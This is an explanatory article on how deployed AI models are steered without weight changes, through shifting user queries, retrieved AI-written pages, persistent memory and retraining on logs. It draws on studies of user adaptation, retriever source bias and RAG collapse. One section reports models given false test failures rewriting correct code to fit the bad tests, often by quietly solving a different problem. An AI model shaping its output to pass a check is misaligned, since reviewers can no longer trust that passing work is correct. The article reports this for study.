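# Implicit feedback to deployed AI models through queries, retrieval, memory and logged use

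## How a model with fixed weights can still be steered

Implicit feedback to a deployed AI model is information about how people received its outputs, other than deliberate ratings. For example, a customer might rephrase a question or close the chat halfway through. This information can change what the model does later, even if its developer never updates the model again. It travels through four channels: the queries people send, the documents the system retrieves, the notes the system keeps between conversations, and the logs the developer uses to train a later version.

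Mechanically, a language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Training sets the weights, and after release they usually stay the same until the next version. Anything else that affects an answer has to arrive through the context window, the material the model can draw on while it produces a reply. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. The window holds the user's query, the conversation so far and usually some standing instructions from the operator (the system prompt). It may also hold documents that a search program has just fetched (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and notes from earlier conversations (persistent memory). If the developer instead retrains the model on new data, the weights change,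 and the result is strictly speaking another model.

Suppose a router company's support assistant routinely tells customers with a dropped connection to restart the router. Within weeks, many customers open with "I have already restarted it", and those who were never helped by the advice phone the company instead, so the assistant receives different queries. A member of staff writes up one of its successful chats as a help article, which the search program retrieves for the next customer with the same fault. The assistant also saves a note to memory that a returning customer has the older router. If that was a wrong guess, the assistant still receives it as fact at the start of every later chat with that customer. At the end of the year, the company fine-tunes the next version (trains it further) on the chats that ended without complaint, including some that ended that way because the customer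 gave up.

*Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's support operation in similar terms. Guidance draws on real conversations, staff flag strong and weak answers that become tests, and specialists contribute datasets for fine-tuning. The company says these parts "form a loop". At several points in that loop, people choose what passes through, whereas nobody at the router company decided that customers should bring harder questions.

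### Policy and observed behaviour

Some notation will save words later. Write θ for the weights. At time t the input x has three parts: a query q (with whatever conversation precedes it), retrieved documents r and memory m. The distribution Pₜ gives the frequency of each such combination in the period. The policy π(y | x; θ) is the rule, set by the weights, that assigns a probability to each output y for a given input x. To measure anything, an evaluator picks a score, for instance whether the answer solved the customer's problem, and g(x; θ) is the average score of the policy's outputs on input x. Observed behaviour is then the average over the inputs that actually arrive:

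Bₜ = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · g(x; θ)

and its change from one period to the next is

Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ = Σₓ [Pₜ₊₁(x) − Pₜ(x)] · g(x; θ).

With θ fixed, g is the same function in both periods, so the right-hand side is zero unless P has changed. But P can change a lot without affecting B if the model does equally well on the inputs that left and the inputs that replaced them. B can change by at most the gap between the best and worst values of g multiplied by the share of traffic that changed.

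A model's score can depend heavily on the mix of questions it is asked, as a 2023 dispute shows. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and the June version did far worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test, on 500 composite numbers, which showed that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The two versions had different weights, but a fixed model that nearly always answered "prime" would score close to 100% on the primes and close to zero on the composites.

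The equation also assumes that x contains everything besides the weights that can affect an answer, including product settings, which are easy to forget. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a line in the system prompt that asked for brevity. The service that gives outside programmers direct access to the model was unaffected. The deleted reasoning and the extra line changed the text in the context window, so they are clearly changes in Pₜ. The reasoning level is a parameter sent with each request, and it counts as part of the input here by stipulation.

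### When outputs change later inputs

A loop exists when the outputs at time t alter Pₜ₊₁, so that different answers this month would have brought different inputs next month. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift. Nothing described so far is a loop. An outage at the router company brings the assistant many unusual questions, and B changes, but the assistant did not cause the outage.

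*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model's success rate falls even though its weights stay the same. One hundred users ask the model to draft a routine email. Those who get an unusable draft leave, those who get a passable one return with another routine request, and those who get an excellent one return with something harder, such as a message raising a concern about their team's direction. The model produces a usable draft for 90% of routine requests and 70% of difficult ones, and 80% of its routine drafts are excellent. In the second round it therefore receives 10 routine and 80 difficult requests, and its success rate falls from 90% to (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90, or 72.2%, because its good first drafts led users to ask for harder ones. A weaker model, whose routine drafts are mostly passable and which succeeds on only 30% of difficult requests, falls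 only to 83.3%. Its success rate over both rounds is higher, at about 87% compared with 82%, although it is better at neither kind of task.

Li's paper belongs to a line of theory that began with loan decisions and traffic forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. They wrote D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In their formulation, a fixed θ produces one distribution, so the data shifts once and then stays the same. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* relaxes this assumption because different groups learn about a model and adapt to it at different speeds, so the same model can keep shifting its own inputs. This seems to describe a chatbot better, since some customers may take a year to discover the restart advice that others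 find in a day.

### Four questions that get run together

Talk of "feedback" to a model tends to merge four questions:

1. Does the channel carry information about how people received earlier outputs?
2. Does the model respond to that information?
3. Does the response change what arrives next?
4. Does anyone, or any training process, optimise through the channel?

The term "implicit feedback" comes from search and recommendation research, where the hope was to spare users the trouble of rating things. In 1998, Oard and Kim's *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* proposed inferring something like a rating from how long people examine a document and whether they save, print, forward or quote it. Such signals are plentiful but are poor evidence of interest. Kelly and Teevan's *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* describes an early experiment in which eight people read some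 8,000 newsgroup articles and rated their interest in them. The best rule the experimenters found was to select articles read for more than 20 seconds. It picked out 30% of the interesting articles, and 70% of the articles it picked out were interesting. Kelly and Teevan warn that the behavior a system can observe may not reflect what the user intended.

Chat makes the signal more explicit because people say what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found that over half of the users' later turns contained feedback, such as a rephrased request, a correction or a demand for clarification. Praise was rare, and users sometimes praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused.

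A model with fixed weights can still respond to feedback within a conversation, because the customer's "that didn't work" is in the context window when the model produces its next answer. Such a response doesn't necessarily create a feedback loop. For example, the assistant may save a note that a customer likes short answers and write short answers from then on, without changing what the customer asks.

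Optimisation needs something that compares results and keeps what scores well. At the programming-tool company Cursor, a training process does this directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the process turns users' reactions to the model's work into rewards and adjusts the weights accordingly. But a company can also optimise through a channel without meaning to. For example, it might give two models to two random groups of users (an A/B test) and keep the one with the higher success rate. In Li's email case, that procedure selects the weaker model, which scored better because it drew easier requests. The selection alone produces this result, without either model pursuing anything.

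### Is it feedback if the model has no memory?

One objection to calling the query channel feedback is that a model without memory cannot detect a shift in the mix of queries. It processes each query independently and keeps no record of last month's questions to compare with this month's.

The objection is right about the model. If the router assistant has no memory and its documents stay the same, it gives the same distribution of answers to "my connection keeps dropping" in March and in June, whatever other customers have written in between. Its policy has not changed, so an engineer who reruns the March queries in June will find no shift in the answers. If a customer mentions the past ("you told me yesterday to restart it"), the model responds to that sentence, not to a trend.

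A model with fixed weights and its users can still form a feedback loop, because the users remember earlier answers. Harm and usefulness depend on the system's behaviour B, not on the policy π alone. If the assistant's good answers on billing encourage people to ask it about electrical safety, where it is unreliable, the number of dangerous answers rises even though the policy has not changed. A change in behaviour calls for a different remedy from a change in policy.

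The remaining channels do more than shift the mix. Conversation context, retrieved documents and memory can change the answer to the very same question. Averaged over the material that accompanies a question q, the answer a customer receives follows

πₜ(y | q) = Σᵣ,ₘ Pₜ(r, m | q) · π(y | q, r, m; θ),

and this moves whenever the document store or the saved notes do, though θ stays put. To the customer it is indistinguishable from a new model.

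Retraining replaces θ itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points out that an ideally trained language model reproduces, for each context, the distribution of continuations in its training data. In this idealised case, changing how often a context occurs makes no difference as long as every relevant context still occurs, so the new policy differs only if the answers in the logs differ. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) isolate the effect of the answers by holding the distribution of inputs fixed and letting only the model's answers flow back into the training set.

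Real models have limited capacity and finite training data, so the mix of that data probably does matter. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three fairly small models on one group of users' prompts and tested them on another group's. On average, these models lost 88% of comparisons with the same models fine-tuned on the second group's own prompts. However, the training answers came from several OpenAI models, so the two groups' data may have differed in the answers as well as the prompts.

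### The channels side by side

The table splits the query channel in two because an ongoing conversation works differently from a change of habit among thousands of users. The delays are approximate.

| Channel | Delay | Where the state sits | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries within one chat | Seconds | The text of the chat | The user, and the operator if it keeps logs |
| Queries across chats | Days to months | Users' habits, and who still uses the product | Nobody directly; the operator can estimate it from logs |
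| Retrieved documents | Minutes to months, depending on when the search index takes in new pages | A company's document store, or the web | The operator, and anyone at all if the documents are public |
| Persistent memory | Usually the next chat | A store tied to the user's account | The operator, and the user in part |
| Logged use and retraining | Hours to months | Logs at first, then new weights | The developer |

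Retraining used to be by far the slowest channel for feedback, but it no longer has to be. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can ship a new version of its model as often as every five hours, which is faster than most users change their habits.

Users may not be able to see everything ChatGPT remembers about them. ChatGPT once saved separate notes, mostly when a user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, in which a background process combines material from many chats into a summary and keeps revising it. Users can read and correct a version of this summary, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, that version may not include every detail the system can draw on, and the list of sources beneath an answer may omit some of what shaped it.

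The same help page shows that the channels in the table can affect one another. Remembered details can change the search queries that ChatGPT sends to the web, and so the documents it retrieves. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train later models, unless the user has turned the setting off. In a system built this way, a wrong guess first recorded as a note about one customer's router could pass through three of the four channels.

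## Changes in what users ask and say

When a customer of the router company writes, "That didn't work, the light is still red," the correction affects the assistant's next answer because it is part of the context. A new chat won't include the correction unless the system has saved it or the customer repeats it.

Changes from one chat to the next depend on users' habits and on who uses the product. They are much harder to measure than the effect of a single message.

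### When the correction is wrong

A model that responds to corrections also responds to mistaken ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, used programming problems to measure the harm this causes. A model writes a program, software runs it on a few public tests and reports one that the program failed, and the model tries again, for up to eight turns. Hidden tests determine whether the program is correct. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that no correct program could pass either. A correct program would fail only those two tests, so a model that solved the problem on its first attempt would receive only false failure reports.

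The experiment covered six models: two small open ones, the same two after further training on multi-turn coding, and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six produced fewer correct programs as the turns went on, and for most of them the largest drop came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs kept getting worse, although they kept improving when the tests were sound. GPT-5 tended to change a program to suit a false result, then undo the change when a sound test came up.

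Most of the models rarely used crude fixes, such as a line that returns the wrong output required by the test for that one input. The most common fault was a program that solved a different problem from the one set, one that made the false test look right. Someone reading the code would have trouble spotting this.

Training for multi-turn coding increased the number of such faults, from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B, one of the small models. When Chen and colleagues added cases with false feedback to the training data, the number fell to 85, and the model had solved 50.5% of the problems after eight turns, compared with 41.4% without those cases. But it did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with sound tests, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming more conservative about accepting any feedback.

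A model may give more weight to a failed test, because it is a machine check, than to a customer who insists that a green light means a fault. But both reach the model as text, and the text alone is often not enough to determine whether the customer's complaint is right.

### Style in long coding sessions

A conversation can also change a model's later answers without anyone reacting to anything. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people working with coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit programs. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy (such as what its favourite programming language was), and discarded the copy so that the original session was undisturbed. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.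 In one example, the model disclaimed any preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept the reserved manner of a standard assistant. On one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler.

Across the 57 sessions, the shift that the paper calls "persona drift" was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, although the name suggests that it builds up. Compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to save space, made hardly any difference. Text from the same session in shuffled order had a comparable effect, and so did text from an unrelated session. The models were apparently responding to the presence of real coding work in the context, not to anything a particular user had said over the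 hours.

The size of the shift depends on the scorer. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across all sessions, but scores from five judge models differed even on the gap's sign. The ranking of the tested models was more consistent across judges. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Context clearly can change a model's manner, but these sessions provide little evidence that a user's reactions gradually weaken it.

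### Questions that the model proposes

Many assistants end an answer by offering to do something more, such as draft the email they have just described. A user who types "yes" sends a query that the model in effect wrote. This closes the loop from the model's output to its next input in only one step.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, measured how often users follow ChatGPT's suggestions. They recruited 300 regular users, who obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donated them. The histories contained 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The researchers had GPT-4o label the turns. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and did not follow one in 24.6%, and the model made no suggestion in the other 57.1%. Users therefore followed about 43% of the suggestions they received.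 The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The increase is large enough that some of it is surely real, but the measure counts steering loosely. It treats users as steered whenever they answer the model's question, even if they are only telling it which router they own. Conversations that contained suggestions also grew longer over the period, which gave users more chances to follow one. The labels for steering matched the human verdict in 75% of a small sample. GPT-4o was also a new model with new weights, so the jump is evidence that a developer can release a model that leads conversations more, rather than evidence that a fixed model came to do so.

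*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, trained only to write the user's next query. The model takes in the conversation and produces three suggestions, and it is trained to maximise the probability that the user clicks on one of them. At launch, an ordinary model with a carefully written prompt supplied the suggestions, mainly to collect clicks. The team then fine-tuned a model on suggestions that users had clicked, trained a second model to predict which of two suggestions a user would prefer, and used those predictions as rewards to adjust the fine-tuned model.

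Clicks are awkward data. Users tend to click whatever stands first, so for the preference data the team kept only cases in which someone had passed over an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. Users are also inconsistent. The preference model therefore gives each suggestion an average score μ and an uncertainty σ, and estimates the probability that users prefer suggestion a to suggestion b as roughly

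sigmoid( (μₐ − μᵦ) / √(1 + (π/8)(σₐ² + σᵦ²)) ),

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. A given lead in score counts for less when either score is uncertain. In live tests, the finished system raised the click rate by 34% relative to the baseline.

Even if ByteDance never changed the model that answers queries, that model would now receive a mix of queries that another model is trained to influence. Clicks on the suggestions don't necessarily mean that users are better off. Someone may click because a suggestion is intriguing or saves typing, and Yin and colleagues concede that the suggestion a user clicks is often merely good enough. A log full of clicked suggestions also no longer shows the company what people would have asked unprompted.

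### Half the gain from a better model

A change in the mix of queries is an adaptation effect if the same people ask differently, and a composition effect if different people arrive or leave. The best evidence that people adapt comes from a randomised experiment run in December 2023 and reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Each of 1,893 participants saw a picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it with an image model, using at least ten prompts. Those whose best image ranked in the top fifth received $8 on top of the $4 fee. The experiment randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts.

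None of the models kept a record of earlier attempts, so any improvement in the prompts had to come from the participants. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, apparently by adding description rather than padding. Their images were also modestly closer to the target, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The researchers reran the recorded prompts on both models to find out where the gain came from. The table gives the average similarity for each combination of prompts and model, relative to DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

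| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Along the top row, only the model improves, which yields 51% of the total gain. Down the right-hand column, only the prompts improve, which yields the other 49% (48% in the body of the paper, because of rounding). Jahani and colleagues attribute this second share to adaptation.

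The gain can also be split in the reverse order, by changing the prompts first and then the model. On DALL-E 2, the better prompts add only 0.0020, a difference that could easily be chance, and changing the model then adds the remaining 0.0144. Calculated this way, adaptation accounts for just 12% of the gain. The 12% and 49% figures are both correct. They differ because the longer prompts helped only a model that could act on the detail, so much of the gain comes from the combination rather than from either change alone. For a company that has already upgraded its model, 49% is the relevant figure, because it is the share of the gain the company would lose if its users kept their old prompts.

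Each person in the experiment used only one model, so nobody experienced an upgrade. "Adaptation" here means that people who used different models wrote different prompts. Because the models were randomly assigned, the difference in prompts must be an effect of the models' outputs. Few other studies of the query channel support such a strong causal conclusion.

Automatic prompt rewriting eliminated 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (margin of error 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Such changes may not harm someone who just wants an attractive picture, but these participants were trying to match a particular one. The model can also receive a different prompt from the one the user wrote, so a company that logs only the user's prompt will misjudge the distribution of inputs its model receives.

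### Habits and newcomers

In everyday use, people seem to adapt far less. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared them with a sample of roughly 1,000 conversations a day from all users who had started in that period. Between the first and last quarter of each person's active days, messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. Over the same six months, both changes were about three times as large in the population as a whole.

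The reason was that newcomers differed from earlier users. Among people who used Copilot for only a few days, and so had little time to learn, later arrivals already behaved as the overall trend would suggest. Moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, even as the average across all users rose. The heaviest users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work, but they had done so from their first days. The totals alone would have made it look as if Copilot's users were learning.

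These are averages, as Hicke and Tomlinson point out, so opposite changes in different people would cancel out. The figures for completed tasks are also uncertain, because two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked.

Users seem to settle on phrasing even faster than on tasks. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. They separated what each opening message asked for from the wording around it ("can you help me", "please", "I need"). Regular users kept bringing new kinds of request, about two for every three conversations, but settled on two to four ways of wording them within about five conversations. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first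 five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

This looks like a habit formed by chance in the first week, but it could equally reflect character, since polite people say "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues tried to remove such differences with a regression that gives each user a personal baseline, and the association remained very strong. However, early use of a word is also a sign of a high baseline, and this kind of model can't fully separate the two. They say their data do not support causal claims.

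Users who have settled into one way of wording their opening prompts seem to change it when they change models. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 through WildChat and moved to GPT-4 when it became available. A user's last few opening prompts on GPT-3.5 were nearly identical in wording. Their first few on GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's early prompts differ from each other. But these users chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task.

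Requests have become less explicit over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among requests for a task, the proportion that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Instead of "translate this to English", for example, a user might write "to English" or just paste the text. Follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier ones, account for part of the fall, but the proportion also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

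Šekrst and Karlić read this as a sign that people now trust the model to work out what they want. That is plausible, but ChatGPT gained many new users in those two years, and Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people changed their habits or the mix of users changed. The opposite happened with DALL-E 3, where people wrote longer and more detailed prompts for the better model. If both changes are adaptation, people write more where detail improves the result and less where it makes no difference.

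### How the experiment and the logs can both be right

Adaptation accounts for half the gain in Jahani's experiment and almost none in the Copilot logs. The results are compatible because the studies covered different moments and conditions.

The experiment covered a person's first 25 minutes with a model. For someone who used Copilot on 40 days, the first quarter of that use covers ten days. If wording settles within about five conversations, as it did among WildChat users, most of the adapting was over before Hicke and Tomlinson finished their first measurement. People could adapt thoroughly in their first week with a product and show no change after that.

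The participants also had reasons to keep trying, because they could see the target picture and the best performers earned a bonus. In ordinary use, people usually stop at an acceptable answer and don't find out that a different request would have produced a better one. The experiment also measured the quality of the results, while the Copilot study mostly measured coarse features of the messages. A router customer who learns to state the model number may get much better answers while writing sentences that are hardly any longer.

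The studies suggest that people adapt in short bursts, when they start using a model and when it changes. Between those bursts, the mix of queries changes mostly because users join and leave. This interpretation reconciles the findings, but none of the studies tested it directly by randomly assigning people to models and following them for months.

Seegmiller and Preum provide some indirect support. Besides the fine-tuning tests, they measured how much WildChat prompts from different periods and regions overlap, on a scale where values near 0 mean that two collections of text have little in common. Prompts differed more by region than by period. The average overlap was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different regions, such as California and Tokyo, even though all of them were in English.

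### Splitting one change into two effects

Suppose the router company's assistant solves 90% of simple questions and 50% of hard ones in both March and June, because its weights and documents have not changed. In each month it has 1,000 customers, who each ask one question. Between the two months, 400 customers leave and 400 new ones arrive.

| Customers | Number | Hard questions, March | Hard questions, June | Solved, March | Solved, June |
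|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present in both months | 600 | 20% | 30% | 82% | 78% |
| Left after March | 400 | 20% | – | 82% | – |
| Arrived before June | 400 | – | 60% | – | 66% |

In March the assistant solves 82% of all questions. In June it solves 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%, a fall of 8.8 percentage points. Write s for the share of customers who stay, a₁ and a₂ for the success rate with them in March and June, l for the rate with those who leave and n for the rate with those who arrive. Then

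B₂ − B₁ = s(a₂ − a₁) + (1 − s)(n − l).

The first term is the adaptation effect, 0.6 × (78 − 82) = −2.4 points. The second is the composition effect, 0.4 × (66 − 82) = −6.4 points. Nearly three quarters of the fall in performance therefore came from newcomers, and the rest came from existing customers, some of whom had learned to ask for more. A manager who saw only that hard questions had risen from 20% to 42% of the total might conclude that customers had learned to ask for more, and overlook the newcomers.

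The size of each effect is unambiguous only because the number of customers stays the same. If the company had grown, the customers who stayed would make up a smaller share in June than in March, and the size of each effect would depend on which month's share one used. The image experiment had the same problem, since adaptation came to 49% or 12% depending on the order of the steps.

The split also doesn't show which part is feedback. The loyal customers may have asked harder questions because the assistant had handled the easy ones well, which would be feedback, or because a router update introduced a new fault, which would not. A change in the mix of users can also be feedback. If the 400 left because of poor answers, or the newcomers came because a friend praised the assistant, then its earlier outputs changed its later inputs.

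### What logs leave open

A company cannot tell from its logs alone whether its assistant's answers changed what customers ask, because the logs don't show what customers would have asked in June if the assistant had answered differently in March. In the logs, a customer who now takes hard questions to a rival service also looks the same as one who no longer has any. And because companies often change the model, the interface and the price within a few weeks of one another, a shift that follows one of these changes may have been caused by another.

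Zhu and colleagues report that the more users varied their wording in their first few conversations, the longer they kept using WildChat. They suggest that chatbots should show beginners a wider range of approaches. That may be good advice, but the association doesn't show that it would work, because people with many uses for a chatbot would probably both vary their wording and stay longer, even if the variety itself had no effect. Only an experiment that showed the wider range to some beginners and not others could determine whether it helps.

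Much research relies on WildChat, which has limitations of its own. Its users reached the models through Hugging Face, a website mainly for AI developers, and knew that others would read their conversations. The dataset labels users only by a coded form of their internet address, so one person with a phone and a laptop may count as two users, and everyone in a shared office may count as one. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the users identified this way had a single conversation. Even among 300 of the heaviest users, conversations averaged 2.6 turns, compared with 6.0 among the people who donated their ChatGPT histories.

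Hicke and Tomlinson also ran their Copilot analysis on WildChat. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations, compared with 5.1% of Copilot's, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%. WildChat's mix of tasks and subjects was most similar to that of Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also contains large batches of near-identical prompts from late 2024 onward, evidently from people running programs through the free service.

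The trends also differ. Research-like questions rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of Copilot's traffic during the study, but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat over a longer period. Using WildChat to predict this change in Copilot's queries would have given the wrong direction.

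## Retrieved documents that carry earlier outputs

In the query channel, earlier answers last only as long as users remember them, but a published answer keeps its wording, and a search program can later place it in the model's context as a source. At the router company, this happens when an employee turns one of the assistant's chats into a help article. On the web, it happens when a blogger asks a chatbot for the year's best routers and posts the reply, which the chatbot then finds the next time someone asks.

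The loop has five steps: the model answers, someone publishes the text, a search engine indexes it, a retriever (the program that selects documents) ranks it, and the model reads it and perhaps cites it. Most answers drop out at the second step because nobody publishes them. The published answers are a small sample of what the model could have said, since a chatbot asked the same question ten times may give ten different answers. *DIVERGE* (2026) points out that developers tune RAG systems to give one reliable answer. The answers therefore vary less than those of a model without retrieval, which narrows the range of views before anyone publishes them.

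### How much published text comes from AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages that a web crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, after correcting for detector errors. It also finds that the share is rising faster than before. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counts new articles and puts the AI-written share at about half, with little change since early 2025. The sample was 55,400 English-language articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The two findings can both be right, because if AI writes half of each year's new articles, the AI-written share of all pages will keep rising for years. However, a steady half doesn't explain why the rise is speeding up.

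Neither figure measures the loop itself, which requires a page containing the model's own earlier answer to the question someone is now asking. Most AI-written pages presumably don't contain one. A search engine's operator could try to keep such pages out of the index, but AI detectors are easy to fool, and they can't identify a chatbot's list of routers once a writer has put it into their own words.

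### Whether retrievers prefer machine-written text

Older retrievers are lexical, meaning they score a page by the words it shares with the query. The standard one is BM25, which gives rare words more weight. Neural retrievers turn the query and the page into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so they can match a page that uses different words from the query. Many systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that puts the best candidates in order.

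In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had language models rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. People who compared a sample of the pairs without knowing their source found the two versions about equally relevant, but the neural retrievers mostly ranked the rewrites higher. With ChatGPT's rewrites of the abstracts, the retriever Contriever scored 24.0 for putting the relevant human version first and 33.0 for the machine version. The re-ranker monoT5 had a wider gap, with scores of 21.3 and 39.3. BM25 scored 24.3 on both, and it favoured the human versions when Llama 2 wrote the rewrites.

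Dai and colleagues called this preference "source bias". They suggested that machine-written text is more predictable to language models (it has lower "perplexity"), and that retrievers built on language models therefore match it more easily. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation mathematically. If the explanation is right, the bias should appear in any retriever built on a language model.

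In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Before this training, Contriever preferred human-written abstracts to machine-written versions by a relative margin of 19.9%. Afterwards it preferred the machine versions by 25.5%, and its preference on Wikipedia passages reversed in the same way. Other retrievers without this training preferred human text on some datasets and machine text on others. Xion and Nejdl also found that the version of a passage that was more predictable to the retriever's own encoder received the higher score only about half the time, as it would by chance.

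Retrievers seem to prefer machine-written text because of their training data. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score passages with these features higher will also score machine-written text higher. Predictability still has some role in this account, but its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, or about 0.1% of the variation.

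The strength of this step therefore depends on which retriever a company installs. Among the five general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested, one favoured human text on 12 of 14 datasets and another favoured machine text on 13. A retriever could also come to rank AI-written pages higher over time as they fill up its training data. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it strongly favoured human text, but when they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, it favoured machine text.

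Commercial search engines use many other signals, and some probably weaken the loop. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported an earlier Graphite finding that people had written 86% of the articles Google ranked highest. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) describes how search engines have also long given up some relevance for novelty to avoid filling a page with near-duplicates.

### When a model reads its own pages

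In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the whole loop using commercial models with fixed weights. Their 1,019 questions had no single right answer. Most asked for a comparison ("What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?"), and the rest asked for advice ("How can I improve my personal branding?"). Each run began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results) had cited for the question.

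In each round, the model answered the question ten times using the supplied pages. It then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the answer. These "self-authored" articles became sources for later rounds, and the researchers tried three ways of adding them. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions and 57 advice questions.

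| Design | What happens in each round | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | Advice questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | New articles replace every source | 10 | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace one | One new article replaces one original source | 20 | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | One new article joins a pool, from which a search program picks ten passages | 30 | 77.2% | 75.4% |

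A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and an advice question did when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Across all models and designs, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. Based on the starting rates that Druck and Smith list, 126 runs (about 8%) already met the definition in the first round, before the model had read anything of its own. In a control without self-authored articles, the answers kept varying as usual and didn't collapse.

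One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. By the fifth round, every name appeared in all ten or in none. A streamer mentioned in half of the first answers was now in every answer, and one mentioned in most of them was in none. Nine separate runs of this question ended with different sets of names. Chance determines which names appear in the first few articles, and those articles make the same names more likely to appear in the next round.

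In the replace-one design, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, when the model had read just one page it had written among five to ten sources. Replacing every source raised this only to 28.7%.

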